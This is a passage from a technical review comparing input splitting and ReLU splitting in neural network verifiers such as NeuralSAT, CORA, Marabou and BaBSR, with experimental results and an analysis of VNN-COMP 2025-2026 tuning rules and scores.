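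NeuralSAT entered the entire regular track in 2026, and the choice of criterion would matter on those benchmarks. A cut-off of 10 inputs would select input splitting for cGAN's large image-generating networks but not for safeNLP, whose network has only about 4,000 parameters. A cut-off of 20,000 parameters would select it for safeNLP but not for cGAN.

NeuralSAT's developers have stated every year from 2024 to 2026 that the tool "does not require parameter tuning" and works on the competition's benchmarks without any. If no one sets the kind of split for each benchmark, the program must choose it, so NeuralSAT most likely has a threshold rule, although the developers don't say so. Even without tuning for each run, the threshold may reflect the benchmarks, because the developers had to pick it at some point and already had access to ACAS Xu when they did.

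Later improvements to NeuralSAT concern other parts of the search. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the NeuralSAT team lists neuron stability, parallel beam search and restarts. Duong et al. likewise name parallel search and neuron stabilisation as the major changes after the 2023 version. Stabilisation finds ReLUs that have become fixed as the search narrows, so the tool doesn't have to split them. The same information would give a stability ratio with almost no extra computation, but neither description mentions NeuralSAT using it to choose between input splitting and ReLU splitting.

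The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same commit, or exact code version, for NeuralSAT. If that is accurate, the team finished its 2026 entry before the 2026 benchmarks existed, and the results would be a rare test of a selection rule on problems nobody had tuned it for. But the team may have forgotten to update the commit in the report, since the rest of the description is also nearly unchanged.

### CORA and the size of the output set

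CORA, a MATLAB toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, is the only one of these five tools with a published formula for choosing whether to split an input or a ReLU. It encloses the network's possible outputs in a zonotope, the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding vectors called generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Every varying input contributes a generator, and every unstable ReLU adds another for its approximation error.

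Koller and colleagues measure the size of the output set Y by its F-radius, the square root of the sum of all squared generator entries. An input with radius rᵢ (half the width of its range) gets the score

s(input i) = rᵢ · ∂‖Y‖/∂rᵢ,

and an unstable ReLU whose approximation error has radius e gets

s(ReLU) = e · ∂‖Y‖/∂e.

In both cases, the score estimates how much that source of uncertainty contributes to the size of the output set. The search then repeats these steps for each subproblem.

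1. Compute the zonotope that encloses the outputs. If it contains no unsafe output, the subproblem is finished.
2. Otherwise, use the zonotope to pick a likely counterexample and run the network on it.
3. If that fails, compute the scores of all inputs and all unstable ReLUs.
4. Split the candidate with the largest score, at the centre of its range for an input and at zero for a ReLU.
5. Shrink each part by removing inputs that the current bounds already prove safe.

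The score exists because other gradient-based heuristics use the network's gradient at a single point. That gradient measures how strongly an input affects the output, but not whether a split would tighten the enclosure.

The formula roughly reproduces the usual rule about input dimension without using a cut-off. For a network with one output, if the slopes and errors are treated as fixed when computing the gradient, each score is the candidate's squared generator divided by the F-radius. If d inputs contribute equally and can together move the output by T in either direction, each has a generator of T/d. A ReLU whose error contributes E therefore scores higher than any input when E > T/d. With five inputs, E must exceed 20% of T, but with 784 inputs it only has to exceed about 0.13%. CORA should therefore favour inputs on small problems and ReLUs on images, and its preference can change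 during a search as the ranges and errors shrink.

The score is also biased toward input splits. Halving an input's range removes only half of that input's contribution, whereas a ReLU split removes the neuron's approximation error entirely. The formula compares the full contributions of both, so it overstates the benefit of an input split by roughly a factor of two. The score also measures the size of the output set in every direction, including directions irrelevant to the property, so a split can score well by tightening the bounds on an output that doesn't appear in the property.

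In the two-ReLU network, the generators for x₁, x₂ and the two ReLU errors are 1, 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The F-radius is √1.5, so x₁ scores 0.82, each ReLU scores 0.20, and CORA cuts x₁. In every later box next to x₁ = 1, the generator for x₁ is still twice that of each ReLU, so on this reading of the gradient x₁ scores four times as high as each ReLU. Correcting for the factor of two would not change the choice. CORA's score therefore leads to the same wrong choice on f ≤ 2 as the one-step look-ahead scores.

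Step 5 helps when the margin is small but not zero. It works much like relaxed clipping in α,β-CROWN: CORA writes the unsafe outputs as a constraint on the inputs and shrinks the input box to fit. For the claim f ≤ 2.05, five rounds would finish the proof without splitting, and CORA performs up to eight rounds after each split. For f ≤ 2, the process never ends, as with clipping.

CORA's method of saving memory may also weaken its ReLU splits. Koller and colleagues write that the queue of subproblems stores only the bounds of each input set. A constraint such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 cuts the square diagonally, so the smallest box around the remaining part is often the original box. For the claim f ≤ 2, step 5 alone reduces the region to x₁ ≥ 0, and the smallest box around the part where the first ReLU is on is still that entire region. Unless the program also records the ReLU's state elsewhere, the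 same ReLU is unstable again in the next step. ReLU splits would then help only as far as they shrink the box, and even a perfect choice between input and ReLU splits would not make the search finish on this claim.

Koller and colleagues tested their score against the local-gradient version on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score | Instances solved | Average subproblems | Longest time (seconds) |
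|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Local gradient | 183 of 186 | 8,580.5 | 85.2 |
| ACAS Xu | Size of output set | 185 of 186 | 620.3 | 15.1 |
| safeNLP | Local gradient | 944 of 1,080 | 6,334.1 | 19.2 |
| safeNLP | Size of output set | 963 of 1,080 | 1,478.1 | 14.9 |

The averages and times cover only the instances that both versions solved. The new score reduces the number of subproblems by a factor of about 14 on ACAS Xu and four on safeNLP, so it is clearly the better way to rank candidates. But both versions rank inputs and ReLUs in one list, and the experiment doesn't include a version that splits only inputs. Koller and colleagues also don't report how many splits of each kind CORA made, so it could have split inputs almost every time on ACAS Xu.

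The paper's other benchmarks are even less informative about the choice, because CORA hardly split anything. With step 5 turned on, it needed an average of 6.4 subproblems on the distribution-shift benchmark, 1.5 on the one for mechanical parts, and exactly one, meaning no split, on the image benchmark that is also called CORA. (These averages include only instances that CORA solved both with and without step 5.) Step 5 made the search slower on average on three benchmarks with two to five inputs. On the two-level lattice networks, the time rose from 18.7 seconds to 36.1. For ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN, the paper's explanation is that "naive input splitting" was already fast.

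It is unclear how many splits CORA makes at once. In the 2025 and 2026 competition reports, the team describes "simultaneous input and neuron splitting", whereas the paper describes a single split of the best candidate in each step. Both descriptions could be accurate if "simultaneous" only means that one search uses both kinds of split. The paper's running-time analysis allows for several new parts per step but gives their number only as a symbol. Splitting one input and one ReLU together would produce four parts, and splitting two of each would produce 16. If the developers set such a number separately for each benchmark, they would be adjusting the balance between the two kinds by hand, even though CORA scores each candidate automatically. Neither the paper nor the competition descriptions give the number or specify whether it varies.

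### The five tools by type of rule

| Tool | Kinds of split | What decides between them | Published numbers | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | ReLUs | Nothing; the order of the network determines the next ReLU | None needed | Fixed |
| Venus | ReLUs, through a mixed-integer solver; probably inputs | Not stated | None | Fixed if it splits only ReLUs, otherwise unknown |
| Marabou | ReLUs in the main search; inputs or ReLUs in split-and-conquer | A time limit, in Elsaleh and colleagues' experiment | 5 seconds, growing by a factor of 1.5 per cut | Mixed in that experiment; competition rule not stated |
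| NeuralSAT | ReLUs; inputs on small problems | Problem size, probably measured by the program | None | Threshold, by inference |
| CORA | Inputs and ReLUs | The larger contribution to the size of the output set | Formula, but not the number of splits per step | Score rule within a mixed search |

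## Controlled comparisons of the two kinds of split

Experiments strongly support splitting ReLUs on image networks, but the evidence for splitting inputs on small problems is much weaker. A controlled test would run one verifier twice on the same problems, with the same bounding method and hardware, and change only the kind of split. Two 2020 comparisons, one by Bunel and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues, come closest to this, but neither fully isolates the effect of the kind of split.

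### How BaBSB and BaBSR choose a split

The common advice to split inputs on small problems and ReLUs on large ones goes back to Bunel and colleagues, who tested five versions of one branch-and-bound program.

| Version | Splits | Choice of input or ReLU | How it recomputes the ReLUs' ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | Inputs | The widest input | Linear programs |
| BaBSB | Inputs | Look-ahead score | Linear programs |
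| reluBaB | ReLUs | First unstable ReLU in the earliest layer that has one | Linear programs |
| BaBSR | ReLUs | Look-ahead score | Quick formulas |
| BaBSRL | ReLUs | Look-ahead score | Linear programs for one layer, quick formulas for the rest |

Linear programs give tighter ranges than the quick formulas, but the verifier has to solve two for every ReLU, one for each end of the range. All five versions also solve a linear program for the final bound on the output.

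BaBSB needs two estimates for every input, and each takes one backward pass through the network, so a choice among five inputs takes 10 passes and a choice among 784 takes 1,568. BaBSR avoids this cost by scoring all the unstable ReLUs in a single backward pass. For a ReLU whose incoming value lies between l and u, let ρ = u/(u − l), and let b be the bias, the constant that the network adds to the incoming value. Let ν be the rate at which the ReLU's output lowers the network's output in the current bound. The score is

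| min(ρνb, (ρ − 1)νb) + gap · max(ν, 0) |,

where gap = −lu/(u − l) is the error at zero from the worst-case analysis. The first term estimates how the bias changes the bound in the worse of the two parts. The second is the error that the split removes, scaled by its effect on the output.

The score assumes everything else in the network stays the same. In the two-ReLU network from the worst-case analysis, it gives each ReLU a score of 1, although splitting just one of them leaves the worst bound unchanged. Bunel and colleagues also added exceptions by hand. On some convolutional networks, BaBSR ignores the sparsest layer until the other scores become small, and then it may choose at random.

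### Results on aircraft and image networks

Bunel and colleagues gave every run one processor core and 20 GB of memory. The time limit was two hours, or one hour on the image networks.

| Problems | Inputs | ReLUs | Input splitting | ReLU splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CollisionDetection (500) | 6 | About 60, plus max-pooling | Nearly all solved in about 10 seconds | reluBaB much slower |
| ACAS Xu (188) | 5 | 300 | BaBSB solves 98.4% within an hour | reluBaB close to BaB |
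| Digit images, small network (1,200) | 784 | 1,226 | BaBSB solves a few easy cases | BaBSR best overall, reluBaB solves none of the easy cases |
| Digit images, large network (1,000) | 784 | 4,804 | As above | As above |

On ACAS Xu, the best earlier tool, Reluplex, solved 79.3% of the problems in two hours, and BaBSB, which splits inputs, reached that share about 100 times sooner. This is limited evidence for input splitting because BaBSB was not compared with an equivalent method that splits ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues left BaBSR out of the tests on small problems because it uses looser ranges, and small networks make it practical to compute tighter ones.

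Bunel and colleagues compared BaB, which splits inputs, with reluBaB, which splits ReLUs, using the same bounds and equally simple rules for choosing what to split. They reported only a small difference between the two on ACAS Xu. Choosing inputs better made a larger difference, as BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. The experiment therefore shows that a good input score helps on ACAS Xu, but it doesn't show that a good ReLU score would have helped less.

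On CollisionDetection, a set of problems about whether two vehicles will collide, reluBaB did much worse than the input-splitting versions. But three other solvers that branch on ReLUs (Reluplex, Planet and a mixed-integer solver) were among the fastest methods. This suggests reluBaB was slow because its bounds took long to compute or because it chose ReLUs crudely.

On the digit images, Bunel and colleagues first ran each method for 100 seconds on properties that a mixed-integer solver could settle in that time. reluBaB solved none, while BaBSB solved some. So when both methods used tight bounds, input splitting did better than ReLU splitting on problems with 784 inputs, contrary to the usual rule.

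This reversal is probably due to the time needed to compute the bounds. One linear program takes about 0.17 seconds on the smaller network. At that rate, computing lower and upper bounds for 1,226 ReLUs would take about seven minutes per subproblem. The programs for early layers are smaller, so the actual time is lower, but reluBaB can't have explored many subproblems in 100 seconds. BaBSB also had the advantage of a look-ahead score.

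BaBSR succeeded because it combined ReLU splits with a score and bounds that are quick to compute. The published runs don't include an input-splitting version with the same bounds, so they can't separate the effect of the split from the effect of the bounds. Such a version would probably still do worse than BaBSR, because splitting one of 784 inputs changes so little.

BaBSR's lead over the mixed-integer solver also shrank as the search grew, and the solver was slightly ahead on the hardest properties of the smaller network. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits. BaBSR stayed ahead throughout on the larger network, where each linear program takes over two seconds, so a one-hour search covers at most about 1,800 subproblems.

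### Small networks on which input splitting did worst

Bunel and colleagues also built 81 artificial networks, called TwinStream, on which the results contradict a rule based on input dimension alone. The networks have 5, 10 or 25 inputs and two to five layers of 5, 10 or 25 ReLUs, and every property holds. The mixed-integer solver came first, BaBSRL did better than both reluBaB and BaBSR, and the two input-splitting versions came last.

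This happens because the networks' structure gives ReLUs in the same layer strongly correlated inputs, so fixing one narrows the ranges of several others. The toy network from the first section, where splitting one ReLU fixes both, is an extreme case. BaBSR's score doesn't include this effect because it is computed as if the other ReLUs stayed unchanged.

TwinStream is artificial, and many of its networks have few ReLUs, which favours ReLU splitting anyway. For example, a network with 25 inputs and two layers of five ReLUs has at most 2^10 on/off patterns. But the set also includes networks with five inputs and over 100 ReLUs, where the worst-case estimate often favours input splitting. A rule based only on the numbers of inputs and unstable ReLUs can't detect that the ReLUs are correlated.

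A second artificial set, PCAMNIST, varies the input dimension while keeping the rest of the architecture fixed. Its base network has 10 inputs and four layers of 25 ReLUs, and the variants have 5, 25, 100, 500 and 784 inputs. Bunel and colleagues report that more inputs made the problem harder in a similar way for almost all methods. If input dimension decided which kind of split is better, the input-splitting versions should have slowed down much faster than the others as inputs were added. This is weak evidence because there is only one network at each dimension, and Bunel and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They also changed the margin by which the property holds, and small margins made the problems much harder, as the worst-case analysis would predict.

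### Input-based and ReLU-based partitioning in Marabou

Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of split in Marabou's split-and-conquer layer, which divides a query whenever the ReLU search on that query times out. One configuration divided queries by splitting inputs and another by fixing ReLUs. Both had eight processor cores and one hour per instance. A third configuration ran the ReLU search alone on one core.

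Among the image networks, TinyTaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image, and the others classify handwritten digits.

| Benchmark | Inputs | ReLUs | Instances | Solved, cutting inputs | Solved, fixing ReLUs | Solved, one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 180 | 175 | 170 | 141 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 128 or 2,048 | 176 or 128 | 200 | 144 | 181 | 175 |
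| Digit images | 784 | 100 to 400 | 300 | 97 | 203 | 151 |
| Total | | | 680 | 416 | 554 | 467 |

On ACAS Xu, input splitting solved five more instances than ReLU splitting, and in all five the property holds. Both versions found 45 counterexamples, and their total times for those were within 3% of each other. On the two image benchmarks, ReLU splitting solved 143 more instances.

Always cutting inputs is a much worse mistake than always fixing ReLUs. Wu and colleagues calculated that a hybrid that cuts inputs on ACAS Xu and fixes ReLUs on the images would solve 559 instances. Always fixing ReLUs solves 554, only five fewer than the hybrid, while always cutting inputs would lose 143. These benchmarks suggest that a developer with time to implement only one kind of split should choose ReLU splitting. Two other improvements together raised the hybrid's total from 559 to 574, a larger gain than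 the five instances from choosing the split by benchmark. One changed which state of a ReLU the solver tries first, and the other tested each ReLU in advance to see whether it could be fixed.

On images, splitting inputs did worse than not splitting the query at all, even with eight times as many cores. An example with Wu and colleagues' settings shows how this can happen. Marabou starts with eight parts and gives each a time limit, in seconds, of a tenth of the number of ReLUs in the network. It splits any part that times out into four, each with a limit 1.5 times as long. Suppose a digit network has 100 ReLUs, a query takes 60 seconds, and splitting one of its 784 inputs makes it no easier. The limit starts at 10 seconds and passes 60 after five rounds of splitting. By then there are 8 × 4^5 = 8,192 parts, each of which takes a minute to solve. Solving them all on eight cores would take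 about 17 hours, while one core could have solved the original query in a minute.

Fixing a ReLU avoids this waste if the resulting parts are easier to solve. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the first 5% of unfixed ReLUs and choose one with polarity near zero. They also report that many possible splits leave at least one part about as hard as the original query.

Marabou's inner search fixes ReLUs in every configuration, so the table compares ReLU splitting alone with a combination of input and ReLU splits. It offers little evidence about tools that split only inputs. The bounds also differ between benchmarks, because Wu and colleagues turn on tighter symbolic bounds and let the search split ReLUs sooner when a problem has at most 10 inputs. They chose these settings by testing combinations on a small subset of the benchmarks. The 10-input cut-off controls the bounds and the timing of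 ReLU splits, but a person chose the kind of split.

The networks also differ in how many ReLUs they have. The TinyTaxiNet network with 2,048 inputs has only 128 ReLUs, and one of the digit networks has 784 inputs and 100 ReLUs. ReLU splitting has an advantage on these networks both because they have many inputs and because they have few ReLUs. The networks used by Bunel and colleagues have up to 4,804 ReLUs, so they are a better test of whether ReLU splitting still works on images when there are many neurons to split.

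### Cutting the input region along a ReLU's boundary

An input split doesn't have to be parallel to an axis. Hjort and Rezine, in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, cut the region along a slanted boundary chosen to fix a ReLU. Their tool, DCut, takes an unstable ReLU and the two linear functions p and q that bound its incoming value z, so that p(x) ≤ z ≤ q(x) for every input x. It then makes up to three parts:

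- p(x) ≥ 0, where the ReLU is on;
- q(x) ≤ 0, where the ReLU is off;
- p(x) ≤ 0 ≤ q(x), where its state is still unknown.

In the first layer, p and q are the same function, so the third part is just the boundary and the cut amounts to an ordinary ReLU split.

Hjort and Rezine illustrate the advantage with a network that computes the larger of two inputs as x + ReLU(y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that the output is at most 1. Linear bounds give 3/2 at first, and repeatedly halving the range of x never brings the bound down to 1. DCut cuts along y = x, so the output is y on one side and x on the other, and both are at most 1.

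Bound propagation needs a box, but the region on one side of y = x is a triangle, so DCut rotates the coordinates to make a new box with one side along the cut. The rotated box is larger than the triangle, and its bound is still 3/2. But the rotated box determines the ReLU's state, and when the verifier repeats the computation in the original coordinates with that state fixed, the bound is exactly 1. The same method would use three leaves to prove f ≤ 2 for the two-ReLU network, as ReLU splitting does.

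Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, an older verifier that splits one input at a time. They ran both on ACAS Xu with a 16-core processor. DCut needed fewer subproblems on 93.5% of the instances. On one instance, DCut verified 64 subproblems and ReluVal verified 33,000. On another, the counts were 17,532 and 621,592.

DCut was faster on only 11.6% of the instances, because it solves linear programs to place each cut and find the new box. On at least 82% of the instances, it needed fewer subproblems but didn't finish sooner, so comparing tree size alone would have favored the slower method.

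The slanted cuts only partly explain the smaller trees. DCut also uses the bounding method of Neurify, ReluVal's successor, and keeps the bounds it found in earlier subproblems. Hjort and Rezine don't report a version with these two changes and ordinary input cuts. Still, their results show that information about ReLUs can help a search on a five-input problem, and a choice based only on the number of inputs ignores that information.

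### Adding unstable ReLUs without changing the function

Testing whether the number of unstable ReLUs should influence the choice between input splitting and ReLU splitting requires changing that number while keeping the inputs the same. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, by Li and Nguyen, describes a tool that can do this, ReluSplitter, which adds unstable ReLUs to a network without changing the function it computes.

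In their example, x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. One ReLU receives x₁ + x₂ + 1, which ranges from 3 to 7, so it is always on. ReluSplitter replaces it with

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5) and b = ReLU(3.5 − x₁ − x₂),

and a third ReLU in an added layer that computes ReLU(a − b + 4.5). Since a − b always equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, the third ReLU returns the original value. Both new ReLUs are unstable. The network had two unstable ReLUs before the change and has four after it, so the limit on the number of on/off patterns rises from 4 to 16. The true answer to the verification problem stays the same.

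Because a and b are never on together, only half of those 16 patterns can occur, except at the boundary where both new ReLUs receive zero. A verifier that detects this needs one extra split for the pair, while one that treats the ReLUs separately may need two. Like TwinStream, ReluSplitter therefore also tests how well a verifier handles dependent ReLUs.

The rewriting also makes input splitting harder. The original ReLU was stable and added no error, whereas each new one has a gap of 1.5 × 2.5/4, or about 0.94, so the verifier may need smaller boxes. Boxes that don't touch the line x₁ + x₂ = 3.5 avoid this extra error, because both new ReLUs are stable there. ReluSplitter changes the number of unstable ReLUs without changing the input dimension, but it also changes the looseness of the bounds and the depth of the network.

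Li and Nguyen tested four verifiers on rewritten competition benchmarks. After the rewriting, verifying fully connected networks for digit images took more than five times as long on average. Some instances from two other image benchmarks had been solved in less than 120 seconds but were still unsolved after 1,200 seconds. The usual advice for images is to split ReLUs, and a ReLU-splitting tool should slow down when there are more unstable ReLUs. These results don't show whether input splitting would slow down less. To test that, one verifier would have to run both kinds of split on a low-dimensional network before and after the rewriting. The difference between the two slowdowns would show how much the number of unstable ReLUs matters to the choice.

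### Choosing between inputs and neurons at every step

CLIPPER, the verifier in *Closing the Loop*, chooses the kind of split at every step. It verifies neural feedback systems, in which a neural network controller repeatedly steers a physical system such as a vehicle. CLIPPER can cut the range of the starting state, which is an ordinary input split, cut the range of the state at a later time step, or split a neuron in the controller. It scores each candidate with MUNI, which measures how strongly the current bound responds to that split, and makes the split with the highest score.

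On 12 standard control problems with 2 to 12 state variables, MUNI never selected a neuron to split. The paper's explanation is that most of the looseness comes from approximating the physics, such as the sines and cosines in a vehicle's motion. On a unicycle model whose controller has 500 neurons, only seven were unstable in the first pass, so splitting neurons could not help much.

That explanation doesn't work for the paper's last example, an emergency braking system that uses a camera. The physics is linear, so bound propagation handles it exactly and the looseness must come from the network. An earlier verifier had left 3,868 combinations of distance and speed undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of them, but a simple calculation of stopping distance could settle 1,105 of those without analyzing the network. MUNI again chose no neuron splits, although according to the paper the remaining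 2,752 cases will probably need them.

MUNI may undervalue neuron splits because it measures only the immediate effect of a split, like the scores that lead to the wrong kind of split on the two-ReLU network. Alternatively, neuron splits might not have helped within the available time. Forcing CLIPPER to make some neuron splits on the undecided cases would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

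The paper's only controlled comparison is between splitting the starting state alone and splitting later states as well, with no neuron splits. With 96 subproblems for each method, splitting later states as well made the final set of possible states 1.4 times smaller on one problem and 1.7 times smaller on another, but took 15 to 25% longer.

Koller and colleagues' test of CORA also had no version limited to one kind of split. So neither experiment measures what the two tools gain by choosing the kind of split by score instead of always splitting inputs or always splitting ReLUs.

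### Bounds, hardware and the middle range

Differences between verifiers can be much larger than differences between kinds of split. Wu and colleagues also ran Neurify, which splits inputs on ACAS Xu, with the same eight cores. It proved 133 properties in 1,438 seconds, while Marabou with input splits proved 130 in 48,954 seconds, or about 11 seconds per proof against 377. Switching Marabou from input splits to ReLU splits changed its number of proofs by only five. It would therefore be badly wrong to credit input splitting for the difference between Neurify and the ReLU-splitting version of Marabou.

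When competition tools differ in both their bounds and their kind of split, their results don't isolate the effect of the split. Single-tool studies have the same problem if the tool changes its bounding method along with the split, as MN-BaB did in the competition.

Hardware has changed the comparison since 2020. Bunel and colleagues needed about two seconds for each ACAS Xu subproblem on one processor core. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, α,β-CROWN examined almost 290,000 subproblems a second on one instance. At that speed a tool can make many more input cuts, which should help input splitting on problems with few inputs. Graphics processors also speed up ReLU splitting, so it isn't clear that input splitting has gained an advantage over it. Wu and colleagues found that input-based partitioning kept getting faster with more than 100 cloud workers on five hard ACAS Xu instances, but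 they didn't repeat the test with ReLU-based partitioning.

These two comparisons provide very little evidence on networks with about 10 to 100 inputs. Apart from the artificial networks built by Bunel and colleagues, every network has either at most six inputs or at least 128. Among the artificial ones, PCAMNIST has one network with 25 inputs and one with 100. TwinStream has many with 10 or 25, and ReLU splitting won on that set, but its ReLUs are correlated by design. These experiments therefore give no good reason to prefer a cut-off of 10 inputs to one of 20 or 100.

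Running both kinds of split on two of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP and the bias field problems, would fill part of this gap, as long as the bounding method stayed as similar as possible. α,β-CROWN's developers could do this without writing a new verifier.

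## Competition results and the rules on tuning

VNN-COMP lets developers set the kind of split separately for each benchmark, so a high score doesn't show that a tool could choose well on a new problem. The results also provide little evidence about which kind of split is better, because several tools with different splitting rules solve nearly every instance in the best-known low-dimensional benchmark.

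### What the rules allow

In their review of the competition's first three years, Brix and colleagues write that the rules explicitly allowed teams to tune their tools for each benchmark and implicitly allowed them to tune for each network. In 2021, teams could tune on an initial set of instances from every benchmark. In 2022 they could still do this, and in practice they also used statistics of the individual networks. They could tune for each network because the organisers pass the network file to the tool's scripts, which can inspect it before choosing settings.

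The rules permit a script that chooses how to split by looking up the benchmark's name, as well as one that chooses by counting the varying inputs. Both earn the same score if they make the same choices, so it can be hard to tell tuning from an automatic rule by the results. Only the script that counts inputs would help a user with a new problem.

The review suggests restricting tuning on some or all benchmarks to encourage developers to build tools that tune themselves. It also suggests generating random networks as well as random properties. Random networks would test how a tool chooses between splits only if they had different numbers of inputs. If every network in a benchmark had five inputs, a developer could select input splitting by hand, and it would probably suit them all.

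The organisers don't appear to have acted on this suggestion. The α,β-CROWN team had its configuration file for ACAS Xu in 2023, and NNV's developers started tailoring their approach to each benchmark in 2024. The 2025 and 2026 rules set no limit on tuning. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues both list "the reduction of tool tuning" as an idea for future competitions, but the 2026 report repeats most of the 2025 paragraph containing it, so the repetition isn't evidence that anyone is working on the idea.

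### New instances from familiar benchmarks

The main safeguard against excessive tuning is that the final run can use new instances. In 2021 the organisers encouraged benchmark proposers to supply a script that generates random instances, and in 2022 they made randomisation mandatory. In 2025 the teams also had to choose their settings before seeing the final instances.

This safeguard doesn't work for ACAS Xu, which has no random part. Its instances are the same every year, so developers can run them all as often as they like before submitting. TLLVerifyBench, the benchmark of two-level lattice networks, also uses no randomness when selecting its networks from an existing collection.

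New instances still come from a benchmark the developers have already studied. A new test image changes the pixel values, but the network and the number of inputs stay the same, so the kind of split that worked on the old images will almost certainly work on the new one. Random instances prevent developers from tuning to individual problems, but they don't test whether a selection rule transfers to a different benchmark.

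New benchmarks don't test how tools handle unfamiliar problems either, because the teams see the benchmarks before the deadline. In 2026, proposers submitted and discussed benchmarks from April to June, and the tools were due by mid-July. Some teams also wrote benchmarks themselves. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in that year's regular track, including NN4Sys and LSNC-ReLU, and the team behind nnenum helped propose cGAN and LinearizeNN. The rules allow this, and everyone can study the benchmarks, but a team's settings for its own benchmark are particularly weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

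### Results on benchmarks with few inputs

Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. report how many correct answers each tool gave on each benchmark. The table shows two benchmarks with at most six inputs, ACAS Xu (186 instances) and Cersyve (12 instances).

| Tool | ACAS Xu, 2025 | ACAS Xu, 2026 | Cersyve, 2025 | Cersyve, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 | 12 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 | 10 | 12 |
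| PyRAT | 185 | 186 | 8 | 11 |
| CORA | 183 | 184 | 11 | 11 |
| nnenum | 186 | 183 | Not entered | 3 |
| NNV | 110 | 177 | 3 | 5 |

The leading tools now get similar results on ACAS Xu. The top five each solved at least 183 instances in both years, although α,β-CROWN splits inputs on this benchmark, nnenum splits ReLUs and CORA does both.

A tool's results can change from one year to the next by as much as these tools differ from each other. NeuralSAT's team listed the same code version in 2025 and 2026, yet the tool solved three fewer instances on ACAS Xu and two more on Cersyve. Either the listed version was out of date or run conditions can change results by that much. NNV solved 67 more instances on ACAS Xu, although its developers described nearly the same verification method. PyRAT proved two Cersyve properties in 2025 and five in 2026, the year it moved to a machine with a graphics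 processor. Its developers described the same division between input and ReLU splits in both years.

These totals also include many instances where splitting is irrelevant, because tools often find counterexamples with a quick attack before they split anything. SuperSimple, which never splits, found all 662 counterexamples on safeNLP. The next table therefore counts only proofs, meaning correct answers that a property holds. The numbers in brackets show how many properties hold in each 2026 benchmark, and a dash means that the tool has no result there.

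| Tool | Kinds of split | ACAS Xu (139) | Cersyve (6) | LinearizeNN (59) | safeNLP (418) | TLLVerifyBench (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Inputs or ReLUs, set in advance | 139 | 6 | 59 | 418 | 20 |
| Vibecheck | Not stated | 139 | 6 | 59 | 418 | 20 |
| NeuralSAT | ReLUs; inputs on small problems | 139 | 6 | 59 | 390 | 20 |
| PyRAT | Inputs on small problems, otherwise ReLUs | 139 | 5 | 59 | 387 | 20 |
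| CORA | Both in one search | 137 | 5 | 59 | 258 | 19 |
| Bright | Probably ReLUs | 133 | – | 59 | 278 | 19 |
| nnenum | ReLUs | 139 | 0 | 59 | 262 | 3 |
| Agate | Inputs | 85 | 0 | 0 | 162 | 6 |
| SuperSimple | None | 54 | 0 | 14 | 161 | – |

On LinearizeNN, which has four inputs, SuperSimple proved only 14 of the 59 properties, so most of the others need splitting or tighter bounds. Every tool in the table from α,β-CROWN to nnenum proved all 59, so ReLU splits are good enough for this benchmark.

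nnenum's results on TLLVerifyBench and Cersyve look like evidence for input splitting. It proved three of 20 properties on the first and none of six on the second, whereas CORA, which can also split inputs, proved 19 and five. But Bright probably splits only ReLUs, and it also proved 19 on TLLVerifyBench. Bright ran on a graphics processor and nnenum did not, and some of these networks have tens of millions of parameters, so nnenum may simply have been too slow on them. Cersyve's networks have only a few thousand parameters, so size is a less plausible explanation there. Those results are better evidence that ReLU splitting alone can fail when there are few inputs, but they cover only six properties.

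SafeNLP has 30 inputs, in the middle range where a threshold would matter most. nnenum, CORA and Bright each proved between 258 and 278 properties, NeuralSAT proved 390, and α,β-CROWN proved all 418. nnenum and NeuralSAT both rely mainly on ReLU splits, but their results differ much more than those of nnenum and CORA, so something other than the kind of split must account for much of the variation. α,β-CROWN's developers don't say in the report which kind of split they used.

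Agate's late bug affected only counterexamples, so its proof counts still indicate how well its input splitting worked. It proved 85 properties on ACAS Xu, compared with 54 for SuperSimple, and 162 on safeNLP, compared with 161. Agate uses interval arithmetic, which gives much looser bounds than SuperSimple's α-CROWN. Input splitting apparently more than made up for this on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but only just did so on safeNLP, which has 30. That fits the usual advice that input splitting works best with few inputs, although two tools on two benchmarks can't establish it.

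Results on another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, show that splitting inputs on a low-dimensional problem isn't enough by itself. The benchmark has six inputs, and 68 of its 80 properties hold. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68. PyRAT's developers say it can split inputs on small problems, but it proved none of them. NeuralSAT entered the benchmark but doesn't appear in the results, which leave out tools that timed out on every instance. One likely reason for α,β-CROWN's success is clipping, which greatly reduced its search on the related LSNC benchmark.

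Two tools can earn the same score on an instance with very different running times. On the first 46 ACAS Xu instances in Ladner and colleagues' list, all of which hold, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds each, while nnenum took between 1.0 and 77.5 seconds. On nnenum's slowest instance, PyRAT needed 1.9 seconds, and both tools earned 10 points. The difference in hardware could make nnenum slower in general, but it was faster than PyRAT on some instances. This suggests that the search with ReLU splits grows much more on some of these networks than on others.

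### What the overall places measure

A tool's overall ranking also depends on how many benchmarks it can handle, how many wrong answers it gives and which competitors enter. The table shows rankings in the regular track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026.

| Tool | Place, 2025 | Place, 2026 | Benchmarks counted, 2025 | Benchmarks counted, 2026 | Wrong answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
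| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 16 | 24 | 1 |
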